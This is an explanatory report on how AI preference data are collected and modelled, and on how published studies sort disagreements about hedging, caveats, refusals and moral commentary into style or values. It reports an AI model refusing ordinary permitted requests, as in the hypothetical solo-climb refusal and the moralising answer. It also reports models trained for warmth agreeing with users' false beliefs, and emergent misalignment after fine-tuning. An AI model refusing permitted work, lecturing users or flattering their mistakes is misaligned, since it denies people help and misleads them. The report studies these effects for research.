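# Stylistic Preferences Over AI Responses That Encode Values

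## Preference data and the division into style and values

People who compare answers from an AI assistant often disagree about which is better, even when the answers contain much the same information. One reader wants a plain recommendation, another wants to know how sure the assistant is or what could go wrong, and a third resents being told these things. Researchers often classify such disagreements as matters of style, like tastes in length and formatting, and separate them from disagreements about values, such as those over politics or religion. This classification has practical consequences because developers train assistants on records of people's choices, and many now adapt assistants to individual users.

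### How a choice becomes training data

Preference data show which of several AI answers to the same question or request a person preferred. In the simplest case, a person reads the prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Datasets may also include rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques. On LMArena, a public website, visitors write their own prompt, see answers from two randomly selected models side by side, and vote. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses an LMArena dataset of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, collected from April to July 2025.

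Developers collect comparisons partly because judging answers is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone, politeness and safety rarely have a single correct answer that a model could copy. Most people can still say which of two answers they like more.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score and that helps to train or evaluate other models. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

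P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer has a 73 percent chance, and with a two-point lead, 88 percent. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

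The formula does not distinguish weak preferences from divided ones. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.4 points, whether everyone leans slightly towards A and wavers or 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly object to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against reading such labels as ground truth, because instructions, time pressure and cultural habits influence people's judgments, and reasonable people may differ.

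### The PRISM dataset

Many preference datasets contain little information about the people who made the choices. To address this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI model. The survey also asked them to write a short "constitution", in their own words, for how a model should always behave.

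The researchers then asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them or expressive of their values, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree about. The participant wrote the opening prompt, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that one rating would not anchor the next. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for choosing that model, such as the answer being well written, and added comments in their own words. Ratings show how strongly a person prefers an answer, and researchers can convert them into rankings but not the reverse.

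PRISM's design limits what it can show about the style of an answer. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from affecting the scores, which left little room for both a full answer and a warning. The sample consists of English speakers and leans White, Western and educated. Participants also chose their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ because they asked about different things. But the researchers found that preferences still differed from person to person within clusters of near-identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

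In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to try models the team had trained on the original ratings.

### Why anyone separates style from values

The case for a division comes mainly from personalization, which means adapting an assistant's answers to one user's stated or inferred preferences. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish adapting to a user's ideology or values from adapting to narrower communication preferences, such as length, formality or technicality. The first kind worries people more because of dangers the paper lists. An assistant that mirrors a user's convictions can reinforce that user's biases and, across a population, sort people into echo chambers. A system with little data on a user may profile them by guessing their values from their age or country. Personalization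 also raises a question of fairness, since people who cannot afford it miss any benefits it brings. The paper also counts greater user control as a benefit, and it recommends that governments and providers limit personalization rather than ban it.

Tastes in formatting look harmless by comparison. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features on which individual raters differed most in one large dataset, and found that the choice between paragraphs and bullet points clearly ranked first. Most raters preferred lists, but the team estimated that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Fitting the prediction to each rater on that feature alone made it slightly more accurate. The team recommends this kind of selective tuning, which would personalize formatting but not politics. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects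 on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) describe a similar ideal, in which personalization would change how a model communicates without affecting its accuracy or independence.

Whether assistants should adapt to users' values is disputed. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) proposes measuring each user's values with an established psychological questionnaire and fitting the assistant's answers to the result. The PRISM participants disagreed about how important it was for a model to share their values. Their ratings averaged 54 out of 100 and spread widely on both sides, while those for factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged in the high eighties.

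The style-values partition is the practice of sorting each disagreement over AI answers into either style or values, but never both. It gives developers a simple rule, which is to adapt style freely and treat values with care. The rule works only if someone can tell whether a given disagreement is about style or values, and published studies draw the line in different places. Telling them apart seems easy for bullet points but is harder for five other features.

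### Five features and the values near them

Hedging is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "it depends". Directness means giving a definite answer or recommendation first, without softening it. More hedging usually makes an answer less direct, though an answer can open with a firm recommendation and hedge the details.

A caveat adds a warning, a limitation or advice to consult someone without changing the main claim, whereas a hedge makes the claim itself less certain. "This route probably takes six hours" hedges the estimate, while "This route takes six hours; check the forecast before you leave" adds a caveat.

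An assistant refuses when it declines all or part of a request, and refusal tolerance is how readily a person accepts a refusal. An assistant gives moral commentary when it judges the user's request, conduct or aims as right or wrong. A caveat about danger is not moral commentary, although some users will hear it as a judgment.

Preferences about these features can involve a person's views on autonomy, risk and paternalism. Autonomy is a person's authority to use their own judgment in decisions about their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the underlying idea as self-government, in which the considerations that direct a person are their own and do not simply come from outside.

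A person's attitude to risk is the weight they give to bad outcomes when deciding under uncertainty. Two people can agree on how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and still choose differently. The orthodox theory of rational choice holds that each possible outcome should count in proportion to its probability. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about the worst possible outcome beyond its share in the average. Inductive risk, a related term from the philosophy of science, is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be.

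Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person for their own good, without their consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Withholding information clearly meets it if the person has a right to that information, but whether they have that right is already a moral question. Warnings are milder, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts them as nudges, which change how a choice appears without removing any option, so the definition here includes steering as well as interfering.

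### One question and five answers

A hiker might tell an assistant about their twenty winters of experience, many of them alone, and ask how to do a certain mountain ridge solo in February. The assistant could answer in any of these ways.

| Feature | Answer |
|---|---|
| Directness | "Go after several cold, settled days. Start at five, take crampons, an axe and a headlamp, follow the crest, and turn back at noon wherever you are." |
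| Hedging | "Settled weather is probably best. An early start may help, and the crest might be the better line, though much depends on the snow. You could perhaps turn back around noon." |
| Caveats | The direct answer in full, then: "Check the avalanche bulletin that morning. A fall that a partner could deal with can kill you when you are alone. Consider hiring a guide." |
| Refusal | "I can't help plan a solo winter climb. I can suggest guided winter trips, or the same ridge in summer." |
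| Moral commentary | The direct answer in full, then: "But going alone is selfish. Your family would live with the result, and volunteer rescuers would risk their lives to reach you." |

Suppose the hiker sees the direct answer and the one with caveats, and picks the direct one. The dataset gains one row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The hiker may have been reading on a phone and wanted less text, or may have read avalanche bulletins for twenty years and not need a reminder. The hiker might also think that going alone is nobody else's business and that an assistant oversteps by bringing up guides. The first reason is a matter of taste and the last is a claim about autonomy, but the row is the same in each case. Choosing the answer with caveats is just as ambiguous, since a person may do so because the caveats make it look thorough or because they believe that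 anyone advising strangers about mountains should guard against the worst case.

Real data contain the same ambiguity. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun take from PRISM, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The participant preferred the second answer. Correctness is the obvious explanation, but that answer was also longer and carried a caveat, and the label doesn't show whether the caveat helped, hurt or made no difference.

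*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) treats this as a general problem of learning from choices. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, other people assume from background knowledge that small classes had something to do with it and that alphabetical order did not. The standard Bradley-Terry model has no such knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

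Researchers can narrow down why raters prefer some responses by comparing thousands of pairs. For example, they can estimate how often answers with caveats win when length is held constant, which is roughly the method of Movva and colleagues. Where raters had written down their reasons, 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one feature the method identified for that pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen features. Researchers can also ask people about their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people the inferences a model would draw from their choices and let them correct those inferences, which improved the model's predictions. PRISM also asked people for their reasons, but the reasons they gave after a conversation correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey.

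Methods like these are good at identifying which feature influenced a person's preference, but they don't show why it mattered to that person. For example, a rating of "too many warnings" doesn't include the person's reason for disliking them. A follow-up question could in principle reveal the reason, but ordinary preference data don't include one.

A preference can encode a value in any of three senses: a person holds the preference because of the value, the preference varies with the value across people, or training a model on the preference also instills the value in the model. The hiker who objects to the assistant's overstepping has a preference that encodes a value in the first sense. The preference of the hiker with the small screen does not encode a value in that sense, though it may in the others.

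The modest form of the thesis is that when people disagree about hedging, directness, caveats, refusals or moral commentary, the feature's label does not settle whether the disagreement is about style or values. The thesis allows that some people dislike caveats only as clutter, and it does not change how bullet points are classified. But a developer who classifies "dislikes caveats" as a style preference will misclassify the hiker who wanted to be left to decide, though not the one with the small screen.

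## How published studies draw the line between style and values

The hiker's choice could fit under style or values, so anyone who studies thousands of such choices needs a rule for sorting them. Some researchers sort the disagreements between people, others sort the features of answers, and one team sorts the questions before anyone answers them. Studies can therefore classify the same feature differently. One paper puts refusing a request in its own class, another treats it as part of a model's personality, and a third lists it alongside tone and style.

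### Style as taste rather than content

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why people disagree when they compare the same two answers. They used two datasets with each annotator's individual judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They either declared a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each answer in about 12,000 pairs a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a wider gap as a significant one.

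The researchers counted a pair as a diverging preference when annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. About 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs met this test. They then read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes.

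| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
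| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the percentages overlap, and adding them would overstate the size of a class. They are also rough, because with samples this small a figure of 20 percent could easily be off by ten points.

To check the scheme, three of the authors labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Here, kappa counts two coders as agreeing only if they gave a pair exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. This agreement is moderate, and the coders often differed about why others had disagreed even though they had worked on the categories themselves.

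The researchers define response style as the class in which preferences depend mainly on "an individual's tastes rather than content", and they exclude refusals from it. They link disagreements over refusals to earlier findings that people's judgments of what is offensive or socially acceptable vary with their background and identity. This suggests that refusals are closely related to values, though the researchers don't describe them that way.

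The list has no entry for hedging, directness, caveats or moral commentary, so disagreements about these have to fall under other headings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, illustrate verbosity with a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and lists factors to consider. According to the other, which is 53 words long, the choice "ultimately depends on the individual's personal preference".

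Verbosity is a fair label, since one answer is almost seven times as long as the other. But the short answer also hedges, with "it depends" in place of a recommendation for either metal. One annotator might reject it for lacking detail and another for being evasive. A third might prefer it because they think the choice should depend on the wearer's taste. Comparing the 53-word answer with one of the same length that recommends silver would help separate these reasons. The distinction matters little for a necklace, but it would matter more if the question were whether to have an operation, and the same two kinds of answer would still be labeled as a difference in verbosity.

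One of the examples of refusals includes moral commentary. A user asked which ways of physically disciplining a pet are acceptable. One response was that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train a pet, and the other began a list of methods. The researchers use this pair to illustrate a disagreement over safety, but the first response also includes a judgment that what the user has in mind is wrong. An annotator could want the assistant to withhold the methods and still dislike the lecture.

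The definition of style is also hard to apply because it depends on the annotator's reasons. The coders were authors of the paper, not the annotators, so they had to infer whether those reasons were about taste or content.

### Style as a separate axis

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models, and general language models acting as judges, can pick the answer that suits a particular person. They needed comparisons in which they already knew the person's values and preferred style, so they invented the users rather than infer anyone's reasons.

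The values come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. Researchers often summarize its results on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The team selected 18 combinations of values found among respondents, such as "Pro-autonomy + Optimistic". For style, they chose verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, each with two settings, which makes 16 style profiles. They paired each combination of values with each style profile to create 288 invented users.

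They then matched 24 survey statements to questions from PRISM. For each question, a language model wrote two answers that leaned towards opposite sides of the survey statement, and the team used further prompts to produce versions in all 16 styles. The benchmark has 165,888 comparisons, some between answers that take different stances and others between answers that take the same stance in different styles.

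Ghate and colleagues describe values and style as orthogonal axes, meaning that a person's position on one does not predict their position on the other. This is true in their benchmark because the researchers paired each value profile with each style equally often, so an invented user who values autonomy is as likely to want confident answers as unconfident ones. This design is a sensible way to test whether a model can follow both kinds of preference, but it cannot show whether real people who value autonomy also tend to prefer a certain level of confidence.

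Confidence, the style family closest to hedging, may not belong wholly on the style axis, because the survey also records how strongly people hold a view. One item states that immigrants increase crime rates, and respondents answer on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". If an assistant writes that immigration "may" raise crime in some places, the benchmark's scheme would treat the "may" as a matter of style, but a respondent with the same reservation might well choose a different answer on the survey than one without it.

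The team's quality checks also favour cases in which stance and wording are easy to separate. They kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1, when told just the relevant preference, always picked the intended answer. In a check of ten core survey items, human reviewers judged 98.6 percent of the samples valid. These checks make the benchmark reliable, but they would tend to remove answers whose hedging blurred their stance.

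When the models had to find the relevant preferences in a user's complete profile, the best of them chose correctly less than 75 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent when they saw only those preferences. When a user's values favoured one answer and their style preferences favoured the other, the models tended to choose the answer that matched the style preferences. Without any profile, the reward models tended to favour secular values and verbose, confident language.

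### Style as what remains when the decision is fixed

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, sorted questions instead of answers. They were building Re3Culture, a dataset on cultural values with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and they wanted questions on which values make a difference. They collected candidates from chat logs, PRISM and other datasets, and used GPT-5.2 to place each question in one of four groups:

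- The question lacks the context needed to classify it.
- Objective facts or rules determine the answer.
- The value stance and main action are already fixed, and only expression or implementation remains.
- Values or social norms determine the central judgment, trade-off or action.

The team kept only the last group. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean it found every question it should and no others. The team later removed questions that seemed unrealistic and those where a change in someone's value priorities would not plausibly alter the core stance or action. They then asked participants to rank the values behind their own written answers, because choices between ready-made answers also reflect factuality, helpfulness and style.

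Under this rule, style is whatever is left once the important decisions are made. The rule works well for a team looking for clear conflicts of values, but it gives an odd result for the hiker, who has already decided to climb the ridge and asks only how. The team would probably discard the question because only implementation remains. Yet the refusal rejects the climb, and the moral commentary calls it selfish, so both answers reopen the hiker's decision. The filter misses this disagreement because it is applied only to questions, and the disagreement begins with the answers.

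### Features learned from the data

All these researchers chose their categories or sorting rules themselves. Movva and colleagues instead used software to look for differences between paired answers, then estimated which differences predicted people's choices. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and applied the method separately to seven datasets.

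The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. These features have no labels, so a language model read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described how the answers differed. Another model applied that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the results correlated with the feature's strength.

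To connect a feature with people's choices, the team fitted this formula:

P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The function σ converts the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and α is a constant. Because ℓ is included, β describes the feature's effect with length held constant. The researchers express that effect as a change in the answer's predicted win rate. These are correlations, so a feature may predict choices only because it tends to occur with something else that influences them.

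The table lists results relevant to hedging, directness, refusals and moral commentary. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless answers, Community Alignment is a multilingual dataset from Meta, and the Reddit data are votes on human-written comments.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
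| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
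| Reddit | Gives a definite answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly, without turning to ethical or social critique | +36 | 24% |

People seem to dislike answers that express doubt instead of answering, which is what the uncertainty features in HH-RLHF and PRISM describe. A hedged answer is different because it still makes a claim. The feature in the table closest to a plain hedge, Community Alignment's feature for answers that say "it depends", hardly affected the win rate.

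PRISM participants marked answers down both for asserting definite opinions and for declining to give any, which Movva and colleagues interpret as a wish for answers that engage with the question in a balanced way. Participants also favoured neutral discussions of religion, by 9 points. A single scale from hedged to direct would not capture this pattern, because the preferred answers are substantive but don't take a side.

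Some features combine traits that this report treats separately. The strongest Community Alignment feature in the table combines directness with the absence of ethical critique, so an annotator who likes such answers may want practical advice, dislike moral commentary, or both. On LMArena, the cautious framing includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to third parties, which mixes caveats with hedges. The software grouped these traits because they tend to occur together in the data, but people may object to them for different reasons.

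Preferences can also reverse between datasets. HH-RLHF annotators favoured answers that turned down violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters penalized refusals more than any other feature. In the LMArena comparisons where refusal was strongest, the refused requests were typically toxic, and the winning answer often supplied unsafe content. The researchers therefore treat the LMArena preference as a safety problem, and tested relabelling some of the votes before training.

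Comparing rows across datasets needs care because the software learned a new set of features for each dataset. A "definite answer" on Reddit is often practical advice, while a "definite opinion" in PRISM often concerns abortion or religion. To compare the same features across datasets, the team chose twelve general ones and used a language model to detect them in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Some effects still changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, whereas Community Alignment annotators marked them down.

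If a feature's effect changes sign between datasets, the feature does not make answers better or worse for everyone. Values are not necessarily the cause, since Reddit users reward jokes partly because of the site's customs. The datasets also differ in their prompts, annotator instructions and kinds of participants.

A preference that looks like a value judgment can also turn out to be something else. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance rather than to environmentalism. Of the annotators, 75 percent placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when the researchers read the examples, they found sustainability in answers to people who had asked about other things. One person who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event was urged to rent or buy second-hand.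 A developer who sorted preferences by topic would wrongly classify this one as a value judgment.

### How the available answers shape the disagreement

People can express preferences only about differences they see. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but Movva and colleagues found that PRISM answers differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they found that answers differed more in content, such as whether they emphasized social justice or recommended practical steps over a change of mindset.

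The explanation lies in how the researchers produced the answers. PRISM drew them independently from its 21 models at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For Community Alignment, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Because one model wrote all four together, their style stayed fairly constant while their content varied. The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

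The team chose this method after comparing people with models. They showed 15,000 people from the same five countries sets of answers to everyday questions and asked each person to choose. The team had written some of the answers to represent opposite ends of a value scale. In every country, people's choices spread widely across the two World Values Survey scales. The team then asked 21 language models the same questions. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

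Even in sets of four answers drawn in the usual way, only 15 percent of sets had at least one answer that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent had at least one that expressed survival values. When the researchers asked for diverse values, those figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. Raising the temperature changed the wording of the answers more than the values they expressed.

PRISM participants mostly chose among answers with a similar outlook. A religious participant might never have seen a religious answer, but would often have seen one model discuss a topic and another decline to. A researcher would conclude from PRISM alone that people disagree about tone and refusal, and from Community Alignment alone that they disagree about tradition, sustainability and community.

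The PRISM disagreements may still involve values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used two broad scales, which they acknowledge do not capture all variation in people's values. A model with a secular outlook that favours self-expression could give all five answers to the hiker, and those answers would still reflect different views on how far an assistant should interfere.

Caution can be classified as either a value or a style. In Community Alignment, answers that promoted "traditional, cautious choices" and respect for authority had a win rate 17 points higher, and this counts as a difference in content and values. On LMArena, cautious framing lowered the win rate by 21 points and looks like a difference in tone. Advising the hiker to consider a guide both recommends the safer choice and makes the whole answer sound more guarded. Whether a researcher describes caution as a difference in values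 or in tone could depend on the other answers in the dataset.

### Refusing as a personality trait

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category than style, which it calls personality traits. These are characteristics that distinguish one model's answers from another's and that people don't usually regard as capabilities. The paper lists 40 of them, including using emojis, being polite, making confident statements, acknowledging uncertainty, raising ethical considerations and refusing to answer.

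The researchers introduce personality as the manner of an answer, as opposed to its content, but several of these traits concern content. For example, whether the hiker gets a route is not only a matter of manner. The researchers' grouping reflects this, since they place refusing under "safety and harm", along with suggesting illegal activities. They place "a more avoidant tone" under tone, although their analysis found that refusing and an avoidant tone tend to occur together.

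To measure which traits people reward, the team had a language model judge which answer in a pair showed more of a trait, then compared its judgments with people's choices. They report three numbers for each trait. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model found that one answer showed more of the trait. Kappa runs from −1, if people always reject that answer, to 1, if they always choose it. Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, so a trait scores highly only if it is common and closely tied to people's choices.

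| Refusing to answer | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LMArena | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| PRISM | 0.16 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

Because the team sets chance agreement at one half, kappa can be converted into a percentage. When one answer refused more than the other, people chose it about 59 percent of the time in MultiPref, 12 or 13 percent in LMArena and 33 or 34 percent in PRISM. LMArena and PRISM have the same strength for different reasons. Differences in refusal are rare on LMArena but people react strongly to them, while in PRISM they are more common and people object less consistently.

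The mild preference for refusals in MultiPref may reflect its prompts, some of which come from an Anthropic collection on harmlessness where declining is often appropriate. An average of 59 percent can also hide a lot of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the same dataset and found annotators divided over whether and how to refuse.

The preference for ethical considerations also varied between datasets. By the same conversion, people chose the answer with more of them about 65 percent of the time in MultiPref and 64 percent in PRISM, but only 49 percent in LMArena. The preference for confident statements varied less, with people choosing the answer that had more of them between 61 and 65 percent of the time in all three.

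The figures for confidence are less reliable than those for refusals, because people find confidence harder to identify. Two authors independently labelled 101 pairs. They agreed 98 percent of the time on whether refusal was relevant to a pair. When both considered confidence relevant, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67 percent of the time.

Language models also disagree about confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat made fewer confident statements than the older GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12). With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, it made more (0.44). Developers who classify confidence as style because it seems simple to measure and adjust have reason to doubt that assumption.

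### Where each feature ends up

The table below compares the studies' classifications. Yao and colleagues classified only questions, so their column shows how their rule would apply to answers. The studies come closest to agreeing on directness, which they tend to treat as style. They differ most on refusals and moral commentary, and they rarely give caveats a separate category.

| Feature | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Ghate and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Movva and colleagues | Findeis and colleagues |
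|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | No category; "it depends" appears in an example of verbosity, under style | Style, as low confidence | Expression, if the stance stays the same | Risk of training overconfident models, where answers express uncertainty | Personality: acknowledging uncertainty |
| Directness | No category | Style, as high confidence | Expression | Widely shared preference, like formatting | Personality: making confident statements |
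| Caveats | No category; likely to count as verbosity | Not covered | Expression, if the main action stays the same | Part of cautious framing on LMArena | No separate trait |
| Refusal | Separate class, outside style | Not covered | Values, if it changes the main action | Beside style and tone in PRISM; a safety problem on LMArena | Personality: safety and harm |
| Moral commentary | No category; appears in an example of a refusal | Not covered | Values, if it challenges the user's stance | Combined with directness in Community Alignment | Personality: raising ethical considerations |

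## What it means for a stylistic preference to encode a value

A stylistic preference can encode a value because the value is a person's reason for the preference, because the two tend to occur together across people, or because training links them. This is partly why the studies sort these features differently. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since any of them can be true when the others are false.

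### Three senses of "encode"

One way to check whether a value is the reason for a person's preference is to ask whether the preference would remain if the person gave up the value. Suppose the hiker who thinks that climbing alone is nobody else's business came to believe that it is acceptable for strangers to intervene. If the hiker then stopped minding the mention of guides, the value was the reason for the preference.

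If people's stylistic preferences vary with their values, knowing how much someone cares about autonomy helps predict whether they like caveats. Training on a stylistic preference counts as encoding a value if it changes the model's behavior in any way that matters morally, for instance by making harmful advice more common.

People can share a stylistic preference but have different moral reasons for it. One person may dislike caveats because they think adults should decide for themselves, and another because they think routine warnings teach readers to skip the one that could save their life. They disagree about how far to protect people, so a survey of many such people might find no link between disliking caveats and either view. Yao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading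 misinformation. The participant from Singapore stressed that information should be accurate and verifiable, while the one from China stressed social harm and public order.

A stylistic preference can also correlate with a value without being held because of it. If older people were both more attached to tradition and more easily tired by small print, people with traditional values would tend to prefer short answers, but not because of those values.

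Training on a stylistic preference can change a model's conduct even when nobody had a moral reason for the preference. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had a language model rewrite the assistant's side of 3,667 message pairs from real conversations to be warmer while communicating the same content, then trained five models on the rewrites. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions and on requests involving conspiracy theories was about 7 percentage points higher than that of the originals. When users stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A developer who trains for a friendly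 tone may therefore also get a model that agrees with users' mistakes, even though people who like the tone haven't asked for that.

Woodruff reports an odder case in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, after training GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The training data contained nothing obviously harmful. Afterwards, 15.9 percent of the model's answers to a standard set of unrelated questions were misaligned, and training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. A fondness for unpopular music is not a moral position, and the people who share it are no more malicious than anyone else. Both experiments show that training on surface features can change a model's other behavior. Because they used answers written by models, not records of people's choices, they don't show that any particular preference dataset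 has had this effect.

A moral reason can also fail to affect the model. If the hiker objects to being steered but most other voters like caveats, training will follow the majority and the assistant will keep mentioning guides.

### The argument against sorting by feature

The case against the style-values partition is mainly about people's reasons. It has four premises:

1. Hedging, directness, caveats, refusals and moral commentary change what an answer does: what it asserts, warns of, withholds or judges.
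2. People disagree about whether an assistant should do those things, and some of their reasons concern autonomy, risk and paternalism.
3. Some of the people whose choices are in preference data chose for those reasons.
4. The data do not show which people these were.

If all four premises are true, a developer who classifies each feature as either style or values will misclassify some people's preferences and will not know whose. The last two premises are enough to support that conclusion, but they could also be true of bullet points if a few people had moral objections to them. The first two explain why moral reasons for a preference are likely to be common with these five features.

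### Asserting, warning, refusing and blaming

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The content is the same each time, so a listener who understands every word may still need to ask how to take it. Force also differs from delivery, such as how loudly someone speaks, because force is part of how the speaker means the utterance.

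The force of an answer does not clearly belong to either what the answer says or how it says it. Researchers who define style as "how" tend to count force as style, along with length and layout, although changing the force of an answer changes what the assistant has done.

Hedging is the clearest example of a stylistic preference that encodes a value. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both make the same claim, but the speaker of the second takes less responsibility for it. On one prominent view, people should assert only what they know, and a hedge signals that the speaker does not know. Philosophers disagree about whether the hedged sentence is still an assertion or a weaker act, such as a guess. Either way, a listener who relies on the hedged claim and turns out to be wrong has less reason to blame the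 speaker.

The other features also correspond to acts. When you warn someone of something, you treat it as bad for them, and when you inform them, you assume they don't already know. Telling a climber with twenty winters' experience to check the avalanche bulletin therefore implies that the climber doesn't already know to check it, as well as that avalanches are dangerous. When the assistant refuses, it turns down a request it could have granted and leaves the hiker without a route. When it calls the climb selfish, it holds the hiker responsible for something bad.

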